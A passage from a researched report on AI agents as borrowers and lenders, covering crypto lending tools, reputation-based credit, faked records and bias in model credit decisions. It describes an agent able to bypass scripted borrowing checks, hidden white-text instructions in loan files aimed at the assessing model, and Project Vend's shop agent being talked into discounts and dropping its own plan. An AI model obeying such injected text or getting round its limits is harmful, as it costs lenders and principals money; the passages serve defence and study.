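Even a corrected script would be a weak safeguard. The agent needs only its key to borrow from Aave, so it could skip the scripts by calling the contract directly. The documentation also lists a setting that overrides the minimum health factor, which an agent with access to the command line could presumably change. Its instruction never to bypass the checks would not stop a thief who had copied the key. Blockchain transactions are final, as *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* stresses, so the principal could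 not reverse a bad loan. The approved amount on Aave is the limit to rely on, and it stays in force until the agent uses it up or the principal revokes it.

Few people seem to have used the tool. Around April 2026, ClawHub showed 1,400 downloads and no recorded installations, although people can also run the scripts without ClawHub.

A developer can put stricter limits in the contract itself. Chainlink's *Agent Treasury* describes a demonstration by Miguel Sanchez in which an agent proposes a loan and a payment, and the owner approves the plan. The contract allows at most $100 per transaction and $200 a day, and requires a health factor of at least 1.6 after the loan. The agent cannot get around these limits by running a different script. The project carried out six real transactions.

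### Floe's loans against a deposit of dollars

Floe Labs, a company that sells payment tools for AI agents, instead uses software to match a lender and a borrower who have each posted terms. Each match is a separate loan with a fixed rate and a length of 1 to 365 days. In the main example in Floe Labs' *Agent Operators*, an agent deposits $10,000 of USDC and borrows $9,500 of the same token. Agents can also use ether and bitcoin tokens as collateral and borrow up to 70 percent of their value.

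The dollar loan doesn't seem to add anything. An agent that spent its deposit instead would have $10,000 available, pay no interest and owe nothing. The borrower has $9,500 and, at 6 percent a year, pays about $47 in interest over 30 days. It may also pay a commission to whoever runs the matching software, typically 0.1 to 2 percent according to Floe Labs' *Core Concepts*. An agent that expects income later could spend the deposit now and refill it when the income arrives.

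The loan could make sense if the deposit earned more than the loan cost, or if the owner had a reason to keep the deposit intact. Floe says repayments build a credit history, which it plans to use for loans of up to 150 percent of the deposit. Loans of that size would be partly unsecured. Borrowing against ether is easier to understand, because the owner gets dollars to spend and still gains if ether's price rises.

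Interest can push Floe's dollar loan into liquidation, although Floe advertises the loan as free of that risk. The loan starts at 95 percent of the deposit, and Floe puts the liquidation level at 95.5 percent. At 6 percent annual interest, a $9,500 loan against a $10,000 deposit would reach that level in about 32 days, though Floe says this takes months.

The other risk is missing the deadline. Anyone can liquidate an overdue loan once a grace period ends, and Floe Labs' *Risk & Liquidations* says that the liquidator receives all the collateral, including any value above the debt. On the dollar loan this would cost the agent roughly $450. On a $5,000 loan against $10,000 of ether it would cost about $5,000, even if the price of ether hadn't moved. Aave's liquidators receive only the value of the debt they repay plus a bonus.

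Floe suspends markets that take ether or bitcoin as collateral when a price deviates by more than 15 percent or the price feed is over an hour old. The suspension blocks liquidations, but it also stops borrowers from repaying or adding collateral, so an agent that correctly tries to do either in a crash may have to wait.

Floe can also borrow on the agent's behalf. Floe Labs' *x402 Credit Facilitator* describes a service in which an agent requests data from a paid website and Floe pays the seller, first borrowing against the agent's collateral if its wallet is running low. The AI model never has to request a loan, though each paid request can add to the debt. The principal sets a borrowing limit, a maximum interest rate and an expiry date, and the lending contract checks all three each time it makes a loan. This is much safer than agent-credit's scripts, because the limits hold even if someone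 takes over the service that does the borrowing.

Floe says it has issued more than 3,000 secured credit lines without a default. For the dollar loans, that record is little evidence of how reliable AI agents are as borrowers, because a lender who holds $10,000 against a $9,500 debt can recover the money even if the agent doesn't repay. The sums also appear to have been tiny. DefiLlama (2026) put the total value locked in Floe at $298 at its peak in February 2026, and at about $1 in early September. A single loan like the one in Floe's example would have been more than thirty times the peak. Perhaps the loans were very small or brief, or DefiLlama missed some of Floe's contracts. By October 2026 Floe was mainly selling budgets and cost tracking for AI agents, and Floe Labs' *Floe Working Capital* listed lending near the end, as an advanced feature.

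### Flash loans

A flash loan needs no collateral, because the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction. A transaction can contain many steps, and if the last one doesn't return the money, the blockchain cancels them all, including the loan. The lender bears almost no risk of default, though a fault in the contract could still cost it money.

Aave's *Flash Loans* lists a fee of 0.05 percent, which Aave's governance can change. Suppose a token trades at $100.00 on one exchange and $100.20 on another. An agent with almost no money of its own could borrow $1 million, buy on the cheaper exchange, sell on the more expensive one and repay the loan. It would make $2,000 before costs and pay Aave $500. Trading fees and the effect of such a large order on both prices would reduce the remaining $1,500, perhaps to nothing. If the price gap had already closed, the transaction would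 fail and the agent would lose only the network fee. Agents can also use flash loans to liquidate other people's loans without any capital of their own.

The size of these loans does not depend on the borrower's own funds. Sui's *Flash Loans*, which covers a similar service on another blockchain, says a borrower can take everything a pool owns. Someone who controls millions of dollars for even one transaction can distort the price of a thinly traded token, then exploit any lending contract that uses that price as its oracle. The flash lender gets its money back, and the other contract's depositors bear the losses.

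Using flash loans takes some technical skill, since the borrower normally has to write a smart contract to receive the money. This is becoming less of an obstacle for AI models that can write code, and Floe Labs' *Flash Loans* describes ready-made commands that let an agent set up such a contract and trade through it.

A flash loan can also leave an ordinary debt behind. Morpho's *Flash Loans* recommends them as a way to build leverage without borrowing and depositing repeatedly. An agent with $10,000 of ether could take a $20,000 flash loan, buy more ether with it and deposit all $30,000 worth in a pool. It would then borrow $20,010 from the pool to cover the flash loan and its $10 fee. The flash loan is repaid within one transaction, but the principal's account still owes the pool $20,010 and now has 3× leverage.

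## Can an agent borrow on its own record?

In 2026 Bank of Bots, a US company that sells financial services for AI agents, announced what it called the world's first loan to an AI agent. According to FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026), the agent's human operator first passed an identity check. The agent then applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received USDC in a wallet on the Base blockchain, with no human involved when the loan was executed.

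These facts all come from the company. The Paypers, a payments news site, gives much the same account without independent confirmation. Neither outlet reports the loan's amount, interest rate or length, the lender's recourse to the operator, or whether the agent repaid. The agent had not yet repaid when Bank of Bots made the announcement.

Bank of Bots said it based the loan "partially" on the agent's blockchain activity but did not say what else it considered. If the rest was the operator's own finances, the loan was close to an ordinary small-business loan in which software handled the paperwork.

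### What the lenders look at

Bank of Bots gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 based on its payment records, including transaction volume, variety of counterparties, account age and past repayments. According to the company's published instructions for agents, the score adjusts a spending limit. An agent with a base limit of $1,000 could spend $1,500 with a score of 80 or more, and $600 with a score below 45. The instructions contain no command for requesting a loan. Much of the score also reflects payments an agent made with money it already had, which are weak evidence that it would repay a debt.

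ClawCredit, from the company t54, gives agents a credit line for buying from x402 sellers. The agent requests a purchase, and t54 approves or rejects it, pays the seller in stablecoins and adds the price to the agent's debt. To register, an agent needs an invitation code and must submit its prompts, its session transcripts and the code of its main decision-making function. It also sends a trace of the model's reasoning with its purchases. According to t54's *ClawCredit SDK for Open Claw*, the risk engine considers how deeply the agent has integrated the service, how detailed its risk data are and whether it has repaid on time, so an agent can raise its limit partly by disclosing more.

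In ClawCredit's first phase, a human repays through a web dashboard, and t54 tells agents not to attempt repayment themselves, so the repayment history largely records the human's conduct. ClawScan's automated audit, *Claw Credit by t54* (2026), warned of broad payment authority and unclear limits, and advised users to require approval before any spending on credit.

Other lenders look experimental. Clawloan's *Agent Documentation* describes loans of up to seven days without collateral, at 2 to 8 percent a year. *Why Agents Shouldn't Borrow Money* (George, 2026), a blog post signed by an AI agent, describes a failed attempt to get one and reports that Clawloan had $71 in total funds and had issued no loans. Nobody seems to have checked that account. The post argues that lenders should fund a specific service, as ClawCredit does, instead of handing over cash. This makes it harder to run off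 with the money, though a borrower who also controlled an x402 seller could buy from itself and collect the payment.

### When default pays

*The Agent Economy* would let an agent stake its reputation on a loan. The reputation is a score based on the agent's record on past tasks, such as whether it finished them on time and followed the rules.

Suppose credit is worth $20 a week to the agent's principal, a new identity costs $5, and it takes ten weeks to build a new record that earns the same credit. Default then costs the principal $205 (10 × $20 + $5). If the lender has no other remedy, a principal who cares only about money gains by defaulting on any larger debt. The table changes one assumption at a time.

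| Change to the example | Default pays above |
|---|---|
| None | $205 |
| Credit returns evenly over the ten weeks | $105 |
| The principal has a spare identity with a finished record, and pays $5 to start another | $5 |
| The principal will shut the agent down in two weeks anyway | $40 |
| The lender can also seize a $100 deposit | $305 |
| The lender recognises the operator under any name and refuses credit for a year | $1,040 |

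Even the $205 limit requires a very profitable borrower. To gain $20 a week from a $205 loan, the principal must earn almost 10 percent a week after interest. If it earned 1 percent, it would need a $2,000 loan to gain the same $20, and defaulting on that loan would bring in nearly ten times what it cost.

A better record doesn't necessarily make a large loan safer. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation determines how much money others entrust to it. As its reputation improves, the agent has more future income to lose, but it also has more money it could take.

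The small lender Moloc lends $10 without a deposit to an agent with fewer than 50 repayments, and $750 to one with 500 or more. If each tiny loan cost a cent in interest and fees, an agent could spend $5 to qualify for the $750 loan and then default on it. A minimum loan size or duration would make this more expensive.

The threat of a lower score also works only if whoever controls repayment takes it into account. It doesn't prevent an AI agent from misreading a due date or losing the money in a bad trade.

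### Cheap names

The renaming problem is older than AI agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large online community whose members meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other gets −1. If both cheat, each gets 0. After each round, some members leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to every name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

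When names are permanent, members can punish whoever cheated in the previous round, and full cooperation can last. But if members can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer. The community can discourage this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment until they have a good record. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, because cheats can pose as newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that if members occasionally make mistakes, or a few are malicious, no equilibrium produces substantially more cooperation than this one. In lending, the dues would be small first loans or high interest rates.

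The model's assumption that names are free fits AI agents even better than people, since software can create a blockchain address instantly. Other parts of the model fit less well, mostly in ways that make default easier. The model assumes that members don't know when they will leave, but a principal can plan an agent's shutdown and default just before it. A principal can also run a hundred copies of an agent and have them all pay their dues at once, which produces the spare identities in the table.

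### Why permanent names would not be enough

Even if borrowers could not change names, their records might not be enough to support lending. In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) studied a small country whose foreign lenders cannot seize its assets. They showed that, under fairly general conditions, the threat of losing access to future loans cannot support any lending to such a country. Economists had previously argued that this threat was why such a country repays.

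The proof assumes that debt cannot keep growing relative to the value of the country's future income. When the ratio is at or near its peak, the country can stop paying and invest the money it would have repaid. It can buy foreign assets that pay out when it would otherwise have borrowed, which leaves it at least as well off as before while using less money. Lenders can foresee this, so they never make the loan.

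In a simplified version, an AI agent has a $100 credit line at 1 percent interest a week. By the end of the week, it has earned enough to cover the $101 it owes. It can repay and borrow $100 again, or keep the $101 and use it to pay for next week's purchases. If it keeps the money, it loses access to credit it no longer needs and stops paying interest. The agent might repay for a while to get a bigger credit line, but the line can't grow forever.

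The theorem's assumptions hold only partly for AI agents.

| Assumption | Does it hold for AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Lenders can only refuse further loans | Yes for an anonymous address; no if the lender can pursue a known operator |
| The borrower can save and invest after default | Yes, if the agent controls a wallet |
| It can insure against the same shocks that loans covered | Doubtful: a country can hedge commodity prices, but an agent can't easily insure against losing its main customer |
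| Lenders compete on equal terms | Weakly, since there are few of them |
| Lenders can observe the borrower's actions | Often not, because the model and its instructions may be private or may change |
| The borrower lives forever | No, and a planned shutdown weakens the reason to repay |

Because of the gaps in insurance and observation, the theorem doesn't prove that lending to agents on reputation is impossible, but it undermines the case for lending them working capital, which they can replace with savings. In the earlier example, a principal who saved $20 a week would have $200 after ten weeks and little further need for a $205 loan.

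Bulow and Rogoff also consider defaults that cost the borrower money outside the lending relationship. Such a loss can support debt only up to the amount of the loss. An AI agent's customers might choose it by the same score that lenders use. If default would cost the agent $300 of future work, that loss could support a debt of about $300, unless the agent could win the customers back sooner under a new name.

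### Faked and inherited records

The discussion so far has assumed that the lender can trust the agent's record. ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, shows that this assumption is optimistic. The standard went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and defines three registries, for identities, customer feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected its identity and feedback records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

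| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

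A Sybil is one of several false identities controlled by one person. The registry stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can open another address and post a review from there.

Requiring proof of payment only partly prevents faked records, because a principal can send real payments in a circle. Moving the same $100 among ten wallets in a hundred transfers creates $10,000 of volume and a varied set of counterparties, for little more than the network fees. Bank of Bots lets one operator create several agents and transfer money between them. Its instructions don't specify whether such transfers count towards the score, or how it would detect the same scheme among outside wallets.

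Even a genuine record may have been earned by a different borrower. An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, so its owner can sell it along with its history. The owner can also keep the identity and replace the model. If an agent repaid 200 loans using one model, that is weak evidence that it will repay using a cheaper model that makes more mistakes. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends that an identity link the operator, the software version, the wallet's authority and past behaviour. ClawCredit's registration form has an optional field for the model.

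Wiping an agent's record every time its model changes would be too harsh. If rebuilding the record takes ten weeks, a principal who updates the model every thirteen weeks would have reduced credit most of the time. A lender could instead keep the evidence about the operator's willingness to pay and test the new model on small loans.

### What identity checks, deposits and sponsors repair

A registry gives an agent a lasting name to which others can attach a bad record, but the agent's owner can register a new name. Gatta and colleagues therefore distinguish the "protocol identity" that ERC-8004 provides from an economic identity, which can be traced to someone who can bear the consequences. A score also doesn't limit losses, as *AgentValve* (2026) points out, so a buyer who relies on it can put any amount at risk.

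Checking the operator's identity is a stronger remedy, but only if the lender adds up the debts of all the operator's agents. Otherwise one verified person could still default through a hundred agents. Friedman and Resnick propose a version that preserves privacy, in which a certificate provider issues each person a single pseudonym per community. Either way, the lender is judging the operator. Whether the operator has a legal duty to repay is a separate question.

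An entry fee would also help. In the earlier example, raising the price of a new identity from $5 to $500 would increase the safe debt from $205 to $700. But the fee would exclude agents with no money, which have the most use for unsecured credit.

A staked deposit, which the agent forfeits if it cheats, has the same problem. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 that it could keep, would earn a $50 fee for honest work and can restart for $5. In Gatta and colleagues' model, if the agent's future reputation is worth nothing and the deposit costs nothing to tie up, the deposit must be $945 to remove the gain from cheating. A reputation worth $200 would reduce that to $745. Most of the security would still come from the deposit, so the arrangement is a collateralised loan.

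In *Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting*, Estevez (2026) uses sponsors instead. A sponsor with $1,000 of borrowing capacity might pass $200 of it to a new agent, leaving $800 for itself. Splitting the agent into ten identities wouldn't let it borrow more, because they would share the same $200. If the agent defaults on $150 before it has earned any credit of its own, the sponsor permanently loses $150 of the $200 it passed on.

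Estevez raises an agent's credit limit when it repays, but by no more than the part of the interest that covers expected defaults, so an agent can't profit by building a record and then defaulting. This makes the limit grow very slowly. Moloc's borrowers can go from a $10 limit to $750 through repayments alone, but under Estevez's cap an agent would have to pay at least $740 in that part of the interest to do the same. The design also works only if the first sponsors are creditworthy, which it assumes.

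## What changes when the agent is the lender?

When an AI agent makes a bad loan, whoever supplied the money takes the loss. Who that is depends on whether the agent lends for a bank, a seller or a lending pool.

| What the agent does | Who loses if it lends badly | How much software decides today |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses loans for a bank | The bank's shareholders first | AI tools check, score and summarise applications, but few act with full autonomy |
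| Delivers to another agent before payment | The seller | Standard agent payments avoid the decision by collecting first |
| Places depositors' money in lending pools | The depositors | Contracts approve each loan by fixed rules, and people or agents choose the pool |

### Banks, sellers and depositors

Banks mostly use AI agents to prepare loans. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that agents cut the bank's compliance review of small-business loans to under an hour, from eight to ten hours. PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) describes a pilot in which closing a loan took a week instead of the usual 30 to 60 days. Bad loans can take years to show up, so it is too early to know whether faster lending has made the banks' loans riskier. PYMNTS also reports that banks often adopt AI lending tools without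 updating their own rules.

Language models may help to predict default. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) used ChatGPT to analyse and rewrite loan officers' assessments, then gave the text to a separate model trained to predict defaults. Both the officers' text and the rewritten version gave better predictions than structured data alone. ChatGPT only prepared evidence, which is a much narrower task than choosing who gets a loan.

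A seller's agent gives trade credit when it delivers something and lets the buyer's agent pay later. If the buyer never pays, the seller loses what the order cost to supply. Suppose a $100 dataset costs $5 to produce, and the buyers would not have paid in advance. The seller profits if more than one buyer in twenty pays. If the order is $100 of computing that costs the seller $80, more than four in five must pay. An agent can therefore give credit much more freely on digital services that cost little to supply than it can lend cash, as long as customers who would have paid up front don't learn that they can avoid paying. Sellers that use x402 or ClawCredit don't face this choice, because they receive the money at once.

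Lending pools have no loan officer, so an agent that manages deposits mainly has to judge which pools have sound collateral and reliable price oracles. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* predicts that agents will transact on blockchains before they do so widely in conventional finance, because software can use a lending contract without opening an account or passing a bank's identity checks. This open access also means that nobody has to check whether the agent is competent to manage deposits.

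### The break-even rate

Suppose a lender pays a funding cost f, charges an interest rate r, and recovers nothing if the borrower defaults, which happens with probability p. For each dollar lent, it receives 1 + r with probability 1 − p, and it needs 1 + f on average to break even:

**1 + r = (1 + f) ÷ (1 − p)**

The table uses a funding cost of 4 percent. The last column assumes the lender recovers half the amount lent, for example by selling collateral.

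| Probability of default | Break-even rate, no recovery | Break-even rate, half recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 30.0% | 17.5% |
| 30% | 48.6% | 27.1% |

Small errors in judging borrowers can turn a lender's profit into a loss. If an agent makes a hundred $1,000 loans at 11.5 percent and five borrowers default, the lender earns $1,925 after paying for its funds. If two more default, it loses $305.

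An agent's errors in estimating default risk also don't cancel out when borrowers can shop around. Suppose every borrower has a 10 percent chance of default, but the agent rates half of them at 5 percent and the other half at 15 percent. It offers break-even rates of 9.5 and 22.4 percent, while a competitor correctly offers everyone 15.6 percent. The agent lends only to the borrowers whose risk it underestimated, and loses about 5.5 cents on each dollar lent, even though its average estimate was right. Borrowers' AI agents would probably make this problem worse by comparing many offers.

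The formula applies over the term of each loan, so annual rates can be misleading. At its top rate of 8 percent a year, Clawloan would earn about 0.15 percent on a week-long loan. Even if its funds cost nothing, it would lose money if more than about one in 650 such loans defaulted.

The same arithmetic applies to deposits. If one pool pays 4 percent a year with no risk and another pays 10 percent, the second is the worse choice once its chance of losing everything within the year exceeds about 5.5 percent. An agent that moves deposits to the highest advertised rate ignores this risk.

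### Why charging more may not help

An agent might try to cover its losses from bad loans by raising interest rates. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss argued that this can leave a lender worse off, because the safest borrowers are the first to leave.

Suppose 80 percent of applicants are safe, with a 2 percent chance of default, and won't pay more than 12 percent interest. The other 20 percent are risky, with a 20 percent chance of default, and will pay up to 25 percent. The lender can't tell them apart. At 12 percent, everyone borrows, 5.6 percent default, and the lender earns about $1.73 on each $100 after funding costs. At 25 percent, only the risky applicants remain and the lender loses $4 on each $100. If more people apply at 12 percent than the lender can fund, the lender does better to turn some of them away, which economists call credit rationing, than to raise the rate.

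Higher rates can also lead borrowers to take more risk with the money. A borrower who keeps the gains from a gamble but can avoid the losses has more reason to gamble when the interest is higher.

An agent could easily miss both effects. If it learned its default estimates from loans at 12 percent, the borrowers in that group included the safe ones, and using the same estimates to forecast profits at 25 percent would give a figure that is far too high. The agent would need to test higher rates on a few small loans first.

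### Applicants who argue

Applicants can also try to persuade a language model to give them better terms. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Customers messaged the agent on Slack and persuaded it to give them many discount codes and some free items, including a tungsten cube. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

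Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which an AI shopkeeper worked with newer models, better tools and a manager agent. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The manager and the shopkeeper used the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, so a bank should not treat a second copy of a model as an independent check on the first.

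The shop also nearly took on a different kind of credit risk. An engineer proposed fixing the price of onions for January, and the manager agent drafted a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which one side would pay the other the difference between that price and the market price. In the exchange that Anthropic published, neither agent asked whether the customer would pay if the price fell. A colleague then pointed out that US law bans onion futures, and the manager cancelled the plan.

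The shop didn't make loans, many of its customers were trying to provoke mistakes, and newer models may be harder to persuade. But loan applicants have more money at stake than people asking for free snacks. In the earlier example of a hundred loans at 11.5 percent, cutting every borrower's rate by two percentage points would reduce the lender's profit from $1,925 to $25.

The shop benefited most from a fixed procedure that required the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The agent also got payment links, which let it collect money before ordering. A lender could go further by letting the agent talk to applicants while a separate program calculates the rate without access to the conversation.

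This is harder when the agent's job is to negotiate. PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI 'Still Too Much'?* (2026) reports that lenders are starting to use AI when borrowers ask for more time or smaller payments. The AI arranges payments under the lender's rules, and staff review cases where the borrower still can't afford the terms. An agent as lenient as the shop's manager would cost the lender a lot of money if it could change those rules.

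### Instructions hidden in documents

An applicant can also try to influence the model by hiding instructions in the application file. A bank statement could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to treat the stated income as verified. A person wouldn't see it, but software that extracts the text would pass it to the model. Job applicants already do something similar. *PhantomLint* (2025) found numerous CVs with hidden instructions, almost all of them to recommend the candidate.

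*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats the applicant's submission as controlled by an adversary. It proposes converting each file to a standard form before the model reads it, and recording any suspected attempt to insert instructions. These steps reduce the risk of manipulation but don't remove it. A lender can also get income figures directly from the employer or bank, and use ordinary code to apply the limits on debt and loan size.

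Conventional scoring models have a related weakness, because applicants can alter the figures they submit. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) found that training models on manipulated data from the lending platform Lending Club made them substantially more robust, but mainly against the kind of manipulation used in training.

### Misread bank statements

A model can still misread an honest application. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 188 cases based on questions that loan officers had put to a working chatbot. Each case included a synthetic 60-day bank statement, and the questions ranged from whether payroll deposits matched the stated employer to which deposits counted as large. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8 percent on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists. On questions about transactions, it typically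 erred by including items that didn't belong, such as counting a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase.

Running the model again would not catch most of these errors. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong for one set of documents if it had got that question wrong, rather than right, for another set. Unlike a loan officer's slip, which may affect one file, a model's mistaken rule can affect every similar applicant. Newer models may score higher, but a lender would still need to check for repeated errors.

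The models made a more troubling error with names. Toles and colleagues inserted deposits from people and companies with English and non-English names, then asked the models which deposits could have come from abroad. Overall, the seven models selected 15.7 percent of the deposits with English names and 74 percent of those with non-English names. The question invited speculation, but a lender that used the answers to decide who must supply more paperwork would burden some applicants because of their relatives' or employers' names.

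### Unequal treatment of similar borrowers

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested four small open models on real mortgage applications that US lenders had denied in Black, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods. For each of 8,373 applications, they made a copy set in a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same, and the only differences the models saw were the neighbourhood's minority share and a slight change in its income.

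Three of the four models denied the original version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 percent of the originals and 34 percent of the copies. Mistral-7B denied both versions at nearly the same rate but for different reasons. When it denied both versions of a New York application from a Hispanic neighbourhood, the reason was "Other", which an applicant can't correct or dispute, for 51.3 percent of the originals and 7.7 percent of the copies.

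Instructing the models to be fair had inconsistent effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Removing the minority share from the file would be more reliable, although a model might still infer race from a name or address.

These results may overstate the problem for a real lender. The models were far smaller than current leading systems, and no human reviewed their decisions. The files also lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood.

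Studies that changed the applicant's own traits found smaller effects, often in the opposite direction. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) varied only names that suggest race and gender, across hiring, lending and medical decisions by four models. It found consistent group differences only in hiring, where they were small and names suggesting white men scored lowest. The study also corrects the statistical error of comparing a six-group gap with the difference between two runs. This comparison can suggest bias where there is none, because the gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is, on average, about 2.25 times the gap between two.

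In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Five approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants from ethnic minorities by 6 points, and some models favoured formal writing or fluent English. The models' written reasoning usually didn't cite these traits even when changing them reversed the decision. Given two applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as acceptable in the other.

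The size and direction of the bias depend on the model and on what the file contains, so a lender has to test its own system with matched applications rather than rely only on the model's explanations.

### What lenders owe applicants

Unreliable explanations are also a legal problem. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must provide a statement of the specific, principal reasons, according to a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau notice reproduced by Justia (2024). A lender that copies a model's explanation into the rejection letter may be giving reasons that didn't drive the decision. It could check by changing the stated factor and running the application again. If the letter cites the applicant's debts but the model still rejects the application when the debts are much lower, the stated reason is probably wrong or incomplete.

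CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that listing the factors that lowered a credit score does not satisfy a lender's duty to give reasons for an adverse credit decision. The CFPB has since archived the circular, but the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice when the decision relies on a consumer report.

US protection against unintended discrimination has weakened. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* notes that the bureau issued a rule in April 2026 removing the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges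 the rule in court.

According to KPMG, the rule still bans treating applicants differently because of a protected trait. A lender that gives its model a neighbourhood's racial makeup, as in the mortgage test, could therefore face a claim. A claim would be harder to bring against a lender whose model produced the same gap from apparently neutral data.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, these systems will need risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the revised Consumer Credit Directive requires member states to let consumers ask for human intervention, including an explanation and a review of the decision. These rules protect individuals, so a company can't rely on them if another company's agent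 refuses its AI agent trade credit.

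## Why give an agent credit instead of a prepaid balance?

Companies that sell credit to AI agents justify it mainly by saying that agents have to pay before they earn and that money in prepaid wallets sits idle. Other arguments for credit are that some hedges need margin and that a ban could push borrowing towards unregulated lenders. The arguments against it are that debt removes the cap a prepaid balance puts on the principal's loss, and that an AI agent doesn't suffer when it defaults.

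### Paying before earning

Suppose an AI agent takes an order for a $100 report and must first buy $60 of data and computing. If the customer pays on delivery, someone has to supply the $60. FF News, introducing the Bank of Bots loan, wrote that an agent without capital "quickly becomes inoperable". Product Hunt's *FIBOR*, written by the makers of a credit service for agents, complains that an agent "needs a human to prefund a wallet".

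Often a prepaid balance is enough, because a principal who has $60 can put it in the agent's wallet. *How AI Agents Pay for API Services Without a Credit Card*, by the payments company ATXP, describes an agent that reaches a paid service at 2 a.m. and stops because nobody is awake to approve the charge. ATXP solves this with a balance and a spending cap that the developer sets in advance. The agent could also ask its customer for a $60 deposit, though the customer would then risk getting neither the report nor a refund.

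Some principals prefer credit because they don't want to keep checking the agent's balance. According to uStack's *Agent Credit*, a principal can set the borrowing tool agent-credit to borrow a little ether whenever the agent doesn't have enough for network fees. A capped automatic transfer from the principal's own account would do the same job without interest.

Credit is hardest to replace when the principal has no money. George, the blog signed by an AI agent, argues that the first capable agents "may be broke" and that the big labs would dominate if only well-funded agents could take part. But a loan can help only if the order is reliable enough. Suppose an agent borrows $60 to fill a $100 order, and three in ten such orders fall through, with the lender recovering nothing from those. The lender must charge about $26 in interest to break even, which is most of the agent's $40 margin.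 If more than four in ten fell through, no interest rate would work, because the lender would need more than the $100 the customer pays.

### Idle balances and the shared fund

Chainscore Labs' *Why Machines Need a Credit System* argues that prepayment forces bots "to hold capital across every chain and asset". Suppose a company has 100 agents, and each needs $1,000 on only one day in ten and gets the money back by the next morning. Prepaying a separate wallet for each agent ties up $100,000, although the agents use only $10,000 on an average day.

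A credit line would free most of that money, but so would a shared fund from which each agent may draw up to $1,000 a day, and the company wouldn't have to borrow. If the agents' busy days are independent, a $20,000 fund is enough on all but about one day in 1,200. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* suggests a related early step for regulated firms, in which their approved agents could pay each other through internal accounting entries.

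If idle money could earn 5 percent a year, the separate wallets cost the company $5,000 a year and the shared fund costs $1,000. A credit line at 10 percent, with $10,000 drawn on average, would also cost $1,000. Credit is therefore cheaper than the fund only if the lender charges less than twice the rate the company could earn on its own money.

*AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) tested pooling on 1,000 simulated agents, ten to an owner. Letting each owner's ten agents share an account cut idle money by 23 to 46 percent. Pooling all the owners' money reduced idle money further, but this benefit shrank quickly when the agents tended to need money at the same time. The table applies the paper's shares to the $100,000 example. A correlation of 0 means the agents' needs are unrelated.

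| Correlation between agents' needs | Shared reserve, as a share of separate balances | Applied to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | $22,000 |
| 0.05 | 40% | $40,000 |
| 0.2 | 64% | $64,000 |
| 0.5 | 88% | $88,000 |

If all 100 agents trade in the same market and a crash makes them all need data on the same morning, they need $100,000 in total, and a $20,000 fund can pay for only 20 of them. A credit line could cover the other $80,000. The lender would probably charge a fee for keeping that money available, and its other customers might be drawing on their own lines that morning.

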